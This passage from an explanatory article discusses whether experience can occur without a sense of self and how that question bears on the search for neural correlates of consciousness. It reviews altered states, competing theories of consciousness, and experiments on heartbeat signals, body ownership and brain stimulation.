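The table applies the five meanings to five cases. The last two columns show whether each case might involve only an unfelt change, or only a change in belief or report.

| | Change in content | Change in global state | Loss of experience | Only an unfelt change | Only a change in belief or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber hand illusion | yes, if the person feels it | no | no | in some people | in some people |
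| Out-of-body episode | yes | doubtful | no | no | no |
| Depersonalization | yes | doubtful | no | no | no |
| Reported total ego dissolution | yes | yes | doubtful | no | doubtful for the claim that the loss was total |
| Anaesthesia | yes, if the person dreams | yes | often, but hard to confirm | no | no |

Some volunteers in the rubber hand experiment may feel that the hand is theirs, while others only point to a different place when asked where their real hand is, or say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. None of them enters a new global state of consciousness, because their brains are processing misleading signals normally.

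In *Altered Consciousness in Philosophy*, Windt lists out-of-body experiences among the typical altered states. For Revonsuo and colleagues, whether such an experience counts would depend on how widespread its errors were. The woman whose right angular gyrus doctors stimulated in 2002 was wrong about where she was, but many of her capacities were evidently intact, since she could describe the experience to the team. Her case looks more like a change in content than a change in global state. The person at the ceiling had been falling asleep and may also have been in a different global state, but that alone wouldn't explain the experience, since people fall asleep every night without seeming to leave their bodies.

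Cardeña and colleagues consider depersonalization an altered state of consciousness (ASC), but people who have it usually perceive the world correctly and know that their bodies are theirs. Revonsuo and colleagues discuss a similar case, derealization, in which a person perceives events accurately but strongly feels that they can't be real. They call this a kind of "meta-ASC" because the person is wrong about how accurate her own experience is. They might say the same of a patient who sees her hand correctly but feels that it isn't hers. Both groups of researchers also describe altered states as temporary, which fits a brief seizure better than a disorder that lasts for years.

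In reported total ego dissolution, the person's global state of consciousness has clearly changed, since she can't think or respond to her surroundings. Whatever else changed is doubtful, because she may have been briefly unconscious, or may have forgotten a faint sense of herself. If she only forgot it, her claim of total loss is wrong, but she still had an experience very unlike her usual ones.

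Loss of experience under anaesthesia is hard to confirm because, as Cardeña and colleagues point out, people can be unresponsive without being unconscious. They may be paralysed, absorbed in a dream, or unable to remember afterwards. A patient who dreams of walking along a beach is in a very different global state from the surgeon beside her, but in the dream she may still feel that she has a body, is somewhere, and is the one walking.

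## How does the answer affect the search for the neural basis of experience?

To find the neural basis of experience, neuroscientists usually compare brain activity when an experience is present with activity when it is absent. Because a sense of self nearly always comes and goes with experience, they may mistake activity that supports the sense of self for activity that supports all experience. If people can have experiences without a sense of self, researchers could study those experiences to tell the two kinds of activity apart.

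### Kinds of neural correlate

The NCC is usually defined as the minimal mechanisms sufficient for an experience, a definition that draws on one the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2000. Owen and Guta (2019) explain in *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* that Chalmers did not require an NCC to be necessary as well, because two different groups of neurons might each produce the same experience of a face.

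A content-specific neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the correlate of one particular experience, such as seeing a particular face, while the full NCC supports experience whatever its content. Enabling conditions let the NCC work but are not part of it. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, give the example of cells in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain, which help areas of the cortex to interact. Even these cells might be unnecessary if enough of the cortex could stay active without them.

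Duman and colleagues describe two further kinds of activity that are easy to confuse with an NCC. Prerequisites help an experience occur, although it could occur without them. Consequences result from the experience, as when a woman hears a bell and then thinks "I heard that".

The brain's processing of the self could in principle belong under any of these headings. The feeling of being located in a chair might be one more content of experience, with its own content-specific NCC. If every experience includes some consciousness of oneself, then whatever produces that consciousness belongs to the full NCC. If for-me-ness is meant in the thin sense, as only an experience's being present to the person who has it, then its neural basis is the same as that of experience, and it makes no difference here.

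### What anaesthesia can't separate

Suppose researchers scan a woman's brain while she is awake, and again under an anaesthetic that leaves her with no experience. Region P is active whenever she experiences anything. Region Q is active whenever her brain represents where she is, whether or not she feels it. Region R is active only when she *feels* that she is somewhere. The table gives invented activity levels for these regions in four states.

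| | Experience and self-representation | Experience only | Self-representation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region P | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Region Q | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Region R | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Comparing wakefulness with anaesthesia uses only the outer columns. Activity falls from 10 to 2 in all three regions, so the researchers would list all three as candidates for the full NCC, although only P belongs there. They would probably also list regions that control arousal.

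With all four states, they could work out the effect of experience by comparing states with and without it, once with self-representation present and once with it absent, and averaging the two differences:

- for P, ((10 − 2) + (10 − 2)) / 2 = 8;
- for Q, ((10 − 10) + (2 − 2)) / 2 = 0;
- for R, ((10 − 2) + (2 − 2)) / 2 = 4.

The same calculation for self-representation gives 0 for P, 8 for Q and 4 for R. Region R responds only to the combination, as we would expect of a content-specific NCC for the sense of self.

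Research on brain injury has trouble separating the neural basis of experience from that of the sense of self. Farisco and colleagues report that connections within the default mode network differ between disorders of consciousness, and that the state of its frontal part can predict which patients in a vegetative state will regain consciousness. This is useful to doctors, but patients who recover get back their experience, their sense of self and much else, so the finding can't show which of these the network supports.

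Many researchers keep a person awake and show her a picture so faint that she sees it only some of the time, rather than compare global states of consciousness. Her arousal stays roughly constant whether or not she sees the picture, but so does her sense of self. Researchers can use this method to find the neural correlate of seeing the picture, but not to learn whether she would have seen it without a sense of self.

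### Filling the four cells

Real states might fill the design as follows.

| | Self-representation present | Self-representation absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Experience present** | ordinary waking life, most dreams | perhaps the peak of 5-MeO-DMT, pure presence and a few experiences in sleep |
| **Experience absent** | perhaps responses to one's own name or face without awareness of it | perhaps deep anaesthesia and extended cessation |

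Only ordinary waking life and dreaming are secure cases. The states in the top right depend on reports, which are subject to problems of memory and wording. They also need evidence beyond reports, because the brain of a man who felt that he was nowhere may still have been tracking his position.

There is decent evidence that a person's brain can process information about her without her noticing. In *Your Unconscious Knows Your Name*, Pfister, Pohl and colleagues (2012) asked people to judge whether a string of letters was a name. Just before each string, they flashed another word and masked it so that participants couldn't tell what it was. Participants recognised other names faster when the hidden word was their own name, but not when it was another participant's name. In *Does Implicit Self-Reference Effect Occur by the Instantaneous Own-Name?* (2021), briefly flashing participants' own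 names also improved their memory for the personality words that followed, though only in people who did well on the task overall.

These effects may not involve much of a self. The brain could respond differently to a person's own name just because they have heard it every day since infancy. *Self-Face Activates the Dopamine Reward Pathway without Awareness* (2021) found that a person's own face, shown too briefly to see, activated part of the brain's reward system but not the cortical areas that normally respond when people see and recognise themselves.

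The sense of owning a body may not have an unconscious form. In *Conscious awareness, sensory integration, and evidence accumulation in bodily self-perception*, Lanfranco, Katyal and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people on a version of the rubber hand illusion with two rubber hands. Robot arms tapped one rubber hand in time with taps on the participant's hidden hand, and the other 18 to 150 milliseconds out of time. Participants chose the hand that felt more like theirs, then rated how clear the feeling was.

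With a difference of 18 milliseconds, participants were guessing. From 31 milliseconds, they chose the synchronous hand more often than chance, and their clarity ratings began to predict whether they had chosen it. The team then replaced the hands with blocks of wood and asked which block the robot was tapping in time. People now did better than chance even at 18 milliseconds, but their clarity ratings predicted less accurately whether they were right. So people can use information about the timing of touch without being clearly aware of it, but there was no reliable sign of ownership that they didn't feel. The test might have missed such ownership, though, because it asked which hand *felt* like theirs and not, for example, which one they would pull away from a hammer.

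Another limitation of all these experiments is that a participant who misses her own name on a screen is still awake, has an ordinary sense of self, and lacks experience of only that word. To find the full NCC, researchers would need someone who has no experience at all while her brain still represents her. Some patients in a vegetative state might qualify, since their brains can respond in complex ways to speech. But *Is the "Minimally Conscious State" Patient Minimally Self-Aware?* (2020) describes a long dispute over whether such responses come from unconscious "islands of function" or from a patient who is aware and can't show it.

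Anaesthesia and meditative cessation may not belong in the bottom-right cell. People sometimes dream under anaesthesia, and meditators may forget what they experienced during cessation. Some self-representation may also continue. An anaesthetised woman's brainstem still monitors and regulates her blood pressure, which requires information about her body. Whether a state belongs in this cell therefore depends on which kind of self-representation a theory is about.

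### Theories that need a self and theories that don't

The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that the brain constantly maps the state of the body, and he calls this map the protoself. In his theory, a core self arises when the brain also registers how an object, such as a ringing bell, is changing that state, and this makes the person conscious of the bell. Dary and Lopez (2023), in *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness*, add that his "autobiographical self", which depends on memory and thought, is built on the protoself. On this theory, someone could lose the autobiographical self and stay conscious, but losing the core self would end consciousness.

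Hyeong-Dong Park and Catherine Tallon-Baudry give the body a different role in what they call the neural subjective frame. Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues (2017), in *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention*, argue for it roughly like this:

1. The brain can process the meaning of a word, keep it in memory and detect errors, all unconsciously.
2. So even elaborate content is not enough for experience.
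3. What is missing is a first-person perspective, the "I" in "I have seen the stimulus".
4. The brain needs a steady signal that marks out the organism as one thing, and the heart and gut supply it by generating rhythms of their own.
5. So an experience arises when the brain combines content with a frame of reference based on these organs.

They prefer the heart and gut to the limbs because people with locked-in syndrome, who are completely paralysed and get no feedback from movement, are still conscious. The third step is the weak one, because unconscious content might lack wide broadcast through the brain, or something else, rather than a subject.

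Higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's also give the self a role, since the higher-order thought represents the person as being in the state.

These theories make different predictions about experience without a sense of self. Damasio's core self is something a person feels, so a convincing case of experience without that feeling would count against his theory. Such a case wouldn't count against Tallon-Baudry and colleagues, who say that the neural subjective frame is not itself experienced, or against Rosenthal, whose higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. To refute the neural subjective frame, researchers would have to show that someone had an experience while her brain was not monitoring her organs in the relevant way. To refute Rosenthal's theory, they would have to show that someone had an experience without representing herself as having it, and nobody yet knows how to detect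 such a representation in a brain scan.

In other theories, the self is one possible content of experience among many. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network spanning much of the cortex makes it available to many other systems in the brain. That information might be about oneself or about something else, such as a bell. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, which doesn't require the system to represent itself. Both theories therefore allow experience without a sense of self, though neither requires it to occur. Suppose researchers could switch off self-processing alone, leaving the broadcast of other information and the wider network of causes intact. If experience stopped every time, both theories would have left out something essential.

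Metzinger belongs to this second group, although he is best known for his work on the self. He explains the sense of self as the content of a model in the brain, and he claims that consciousness can continue without a first-person perspective. In a 2009 paper, he and Blanke asked what a person needs in order to feel like a self, which is a different question from what she needs to be conscious.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness comes from the way the brain predicts and controls the living body. *From hidden springs to endless oceans* (Sladky, 2026) quotes him as saying that experiences of having or being a body are "Bayesian best guesses designed by evolution to keep us alive". A guess can change or fail, so Seth can accept that any particular form of the sense of self might disappear, and even that a person might have an experience in which nothing feels like a self.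 But he should expect the brain to keep regulating the body during such an experience, even when the person feels no body. Experience in a system with no body to regulate would be a problem for his view.

Mark Solms, whom Sladky also discusses, traces consciousness to feelings that arise in and around the brainstem, through which an animal senses how well it is doing. Bliss without a sense of self fits his view fairly well, though a state that felt neither good nor bad would be harder to reconcile with it.

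### Heartbeats and faint gratings

If self-processing helps to make a state conscious, changes in self-processing should affect what people perceive. In 2014, Park, Tallon-Baudry and colleagues tested this with 17 people, who looked at a mark on a screen. The mark turned red, and after a varying delay a striped patch appeared, so faint that people saw it only some of the time. When nothing appeared, participants claimed to see something in just 2.6 per cent of trials.

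The team recorded the brain's magnetic response to each heartbeat. Before the patch appeared, these responses were larger when people went on to see it than when they missed it. The difference came from the lower front part of the brain's midline and from the right inferior parietal lobule. It accounted for a 5 to 10 percentage point difference in how often people saw the patch, about as much as directing their attention to the right place in an earlier experiment. When the responses were larger, people were also better at telling whether a patch was there, not just more willing to say yes.

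The brain's response to heartbeats differed before hits and misses, but heart rate, blood pressure and breathing were the same, as were two signs of alertness, pupil size and the alpha rhythm. In other experiments by the group, responses to heartbeats also varied with how far a passing thought was about the person thinking it. *Neural responses to heartbeats distinguish self from other during imagination* (2019) found that these responses differed in the anterior precuneus and posterior cingulate between imagining oneself and imagining a friend.

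The brain's responses to heartbeats are therefore related to both the self and seeing, but it's less clear that they help people see *because* they are related to the self. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that some third factor could affect both. A newer study suggests that arousal could be such a factor. Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal*, let 51 people's minds wander, asked them from time to time how aroused they felt, and found that the brain's response to heartbeats varied with their arousal. Park's participants reported only whether they had seen a patch, so felt arousal could have had an effect that pupil size didn't reveal.

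The effect also seems to differ between the senses. *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* (2020) used faint stimuli that people feel rather than see. People detected fewer of them after a larger response to the heartbeat, apparently because they had become more cautious about reporting a sensation. This is hard to reconcile with the neural subjective frame, which was supposed to apply to experience generally. If a stronger signal from the body means a stronger sense of "I", it should help people detect touch as well.

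### Seeing a hand as one's own

van der Hoort, Reingardt and Ehrsson (2017), in *Body ownership promotes visual awareness*, manipulated the sense of self directly. They used binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and the person sees mostly one at a time, switching between them every few seconds. One eye saw a stranger's hand, and the other saw a rapidly changing patchwork of blue rectangles. Participants held down a button whenever they saw mainly the hand.

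In the first experiment, 30 people watched a ball on a stick stroke the hand in the picture. When the experimenter also stroked each participant's own hidden hand at the same time, many came to feel that the hand in the picture was theirs. Participants saw the pictured hand 43.6 per cent of the time when their own hand was stroked too, compared with 39.1 per cent when they only watched the stroking.

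Matching touch might have brought the picture into awareness even without a sense of ownership, so a second experiment with another 30 people also showed the hand upside down, which weakens the illusion. With the hand the right way up, matching touch raised the share of time people saw the hand from 35.6 to 39.9 per cent. With the hand upside down, it made practically no difference (36.4 and 36.5 per cent). This is good evidence that ownership matters. In the first experiment, people with a stronger illusion also saw the hand for longer, which supports the same conclusion, but the link was weaker in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

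Not everything about oneself has this advantage. *Interplay between Narrative and Bodily Self in Access to Consciousness* (Noel, Blanke and colleagues, 2017) found that words describing a participant's own character reached awareness no more readily than other words. The advantage may be limited to the body, or even to parts a person might need to protect.

### Influence without necessity

Van der Hoort and colleagues' result can't establish that experience needs a self. They compare the effect of ownership to raising the contrast of a picture. A high-contrast picture also dominates more often in rivalry, but nobody concludes from this that all experience requires high contrast. Participants also spent more than half their time seeing mainly blue rectangles, which nobody felt were part of their bodies. The researchers leave open whether ownership acts on awareness directly or only strengthens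 the signal at an earlier stage of vision.

Park's experiment has the same limitation. On trials where the response to the heartbeat was smaller and people missed the faint patch, they were still looking at a red mark on a screen, so they were still having experiences. In Duman and colleagues' terms, the response behaves like a prerequisite, which helps an experience occur but isn't required for it.

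A better test is to remove the influence and see what remains, as brain damage has done for one effect of the heartbeat. Monti and Aglioti (2026) report in *The Mind From Within* that people find it harder to see pictures that flash in time with their heartbeat, but that this interference disappears after damage to the front part of the insula. The patients can evidently still see, since researchers were able to test them. This shows that a bodily signal can shape visual awareness without being needed for it, although Park found a different effect, and these patients still have other routes from the heart to the brain.

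Nobody has done the same with the whole neural subjective frame. Signals from the heart reach the brain through several nerves, the spinal cord and perhaps the skin of the chest, and most of the nerves also carry signals the other way. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues suggest finding out how the brain combines these signals with vision, and then disrupting that step with magnetic pulses. If they are right, the disruption should stop people from having any visual experience while their visual cortex continues to process the image.

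Monti and Aglioti also report that responses to heartbeats help to distinguish minimally conscious patients from those in a vegetative state, as Tallon-Baudry would expect. But the two groups differ in much besides their sense of self, which is also the problem with comparing wakefulness and anaesthesia.

### Where the two maps overlap

Many neuroscientists now look for both the full NCC and the NCCs of particular contents towards the back of the cortex, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Much of the evidence on the bodily self points to the same region. Dary and Lopez compare two maps to see how much they overlap.

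One map comes from 67 people with epilepsy whose doctors stimulated sites across the brain. Stimulating the areas that handle sight, touch and movement most often produced an experience, while stimulating most of the frontal lobe seldom did. The other map combines published cases from 1937 to 2022, in which 221 people reported a disturbed bodily self during stimulation. These cases cluster in six places: the middle cingulate cortex, the inferior parietal lobule, the supplementary motor area, the posterior insula, the precuneus, and the hippocampus and amygdala. Dary and Lopez find a strong overlap between the maps and conclude that consciousness of a bodily self may share mechanisms with conscious experience in general.

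Some overlap between the maps was bound to occur, because any site that produces the feeling of having left one's body also produces an experience. It is also unclear which map some reports belong on. Dary and Lopez count feelings of falling or flying as experiences without self-representation, but out-of-body experiences as disturbances of the self. Yet a patient who feels that she is falling has a feeling about herself, and Lyu's team counted very similar reports from the anterior precuneus as changes in the bodily self. If we moved such cases from one map to the other, the overlap might shrink or grow.

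The maps are also coarse, so two functions that appear in the same area may not use the same neurons. They combine data from different patients, although Lyu's team found that sites a few millimetres apart can respond quite differently. Most of the 221 patients never answered a structured set of questions about their experience. Few studies stimulated structures below the cortex, and none stimulated the brainstem, where Damasio and Solms would look first.

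Awareness of oneself and awareness of the surroundings may also depend on different brain networks. Farisco and colleagues describe one along the midline for the self and another towards the sides of the brain for the surroundings, with activity in one tending to fall as it rises in the other. That would make awareness of oneself one kind of conscious content, as global workspace theory supposes. But researchers identified the midline network mainly through people's thoughts about themselves, so low activity there is little evidence about whether a more basic bodily self was present.

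### What could come off the list

If selfless experience is real, some regions that researchers now suspect are part of the full NCC are not. To rule out a region, researchers would have to show that a person had an experience while the region was not performing its usual function. The region might still be the content-specific NCC for feeling located or for owning a body, but it would not support every experience.

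Brain damage alone, without evidence from drugs or meditation, suggests that experience doesn't require a few regions. The man known as R was conscious despite having lost nearly all of his insula and anterior cingulate and much of his medial prefrontal cortex. Dary and Lopez describe a study of 70 people with strokes, some of whom took another person's limb for their own. Those who did tended to have damage to the fibres that connect premotor cortex with parietal and temporal areas, but they were conscious enough to tell the researchers whose limb they thought it was. Chalmers would be wary of such cases, because a damaged brain may come to produce experience differently from a healthy one. Strokes also usually spare the other side of the brain, which may still support experience.

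The most interesting candidates for removal are the anterior precuneus, the posterior cingulate and the inferior parietal lobule, because they lie in or near the zone where many researchers expect to find the full NCC. Researchers have recorded reduced posteromedial activity in meditators. This is preliminary evidence, but the activity may not have stopped entirely, and the meditators may have lost more than their sense of self. Stronger evidence would come from a person who saw a light or heard a bell as clearly as usual but had no sense of being anywhere, while the signals that normally track her felt location were absent.

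Even that might not persuade everyone. On integrated information theory, a quiet precuneus could remain part of the full NCC, because silent neurons can contribute to experience too. The theory's defenders would want evidence that experience continues when the region is disabled, not merely quiet. Chalmers's definition also allows one kind of experience to have several neural bases, so selfless experience might depend on a different mechanism from ordinary experience. The precuneus could then still be part of the neural basis of ordinary experience, even if selfless experience doesn't involve it.

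Sladky proposes such a second mechanism. He starts from a theory that the cortex developed outwards from two older structures. The part that grew from around the amygdala, including the insula, models the body and what matters to it. The part that grew from around the hippocampus models the world without putting oneself at the centre. He suggests that selfless experience occurs when the hippocampal system works uncoupled from the amygdala, insula and brainstem.

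Sladky's proposal is a hypothesis without new data, and some existing findings fit it poorly. Stimulating the hippocampus and its surroundings can disturb the bodily self, and patterns of activity there reveal where people feel they are. Hippocampal activity also *fell* in volunteers given DMT, and the fall was related to changes in their sense of self. Sladky could reply that DMT fills the mind with visions, whereas his proposal is about experience with almost nothing in it. He suggests testing it by showing people in a scanner their own brain activity while they learn to increase activity in the hippocampal system. If they succeeded and still felt like the person lying in the scanner, that would count against the proposal.
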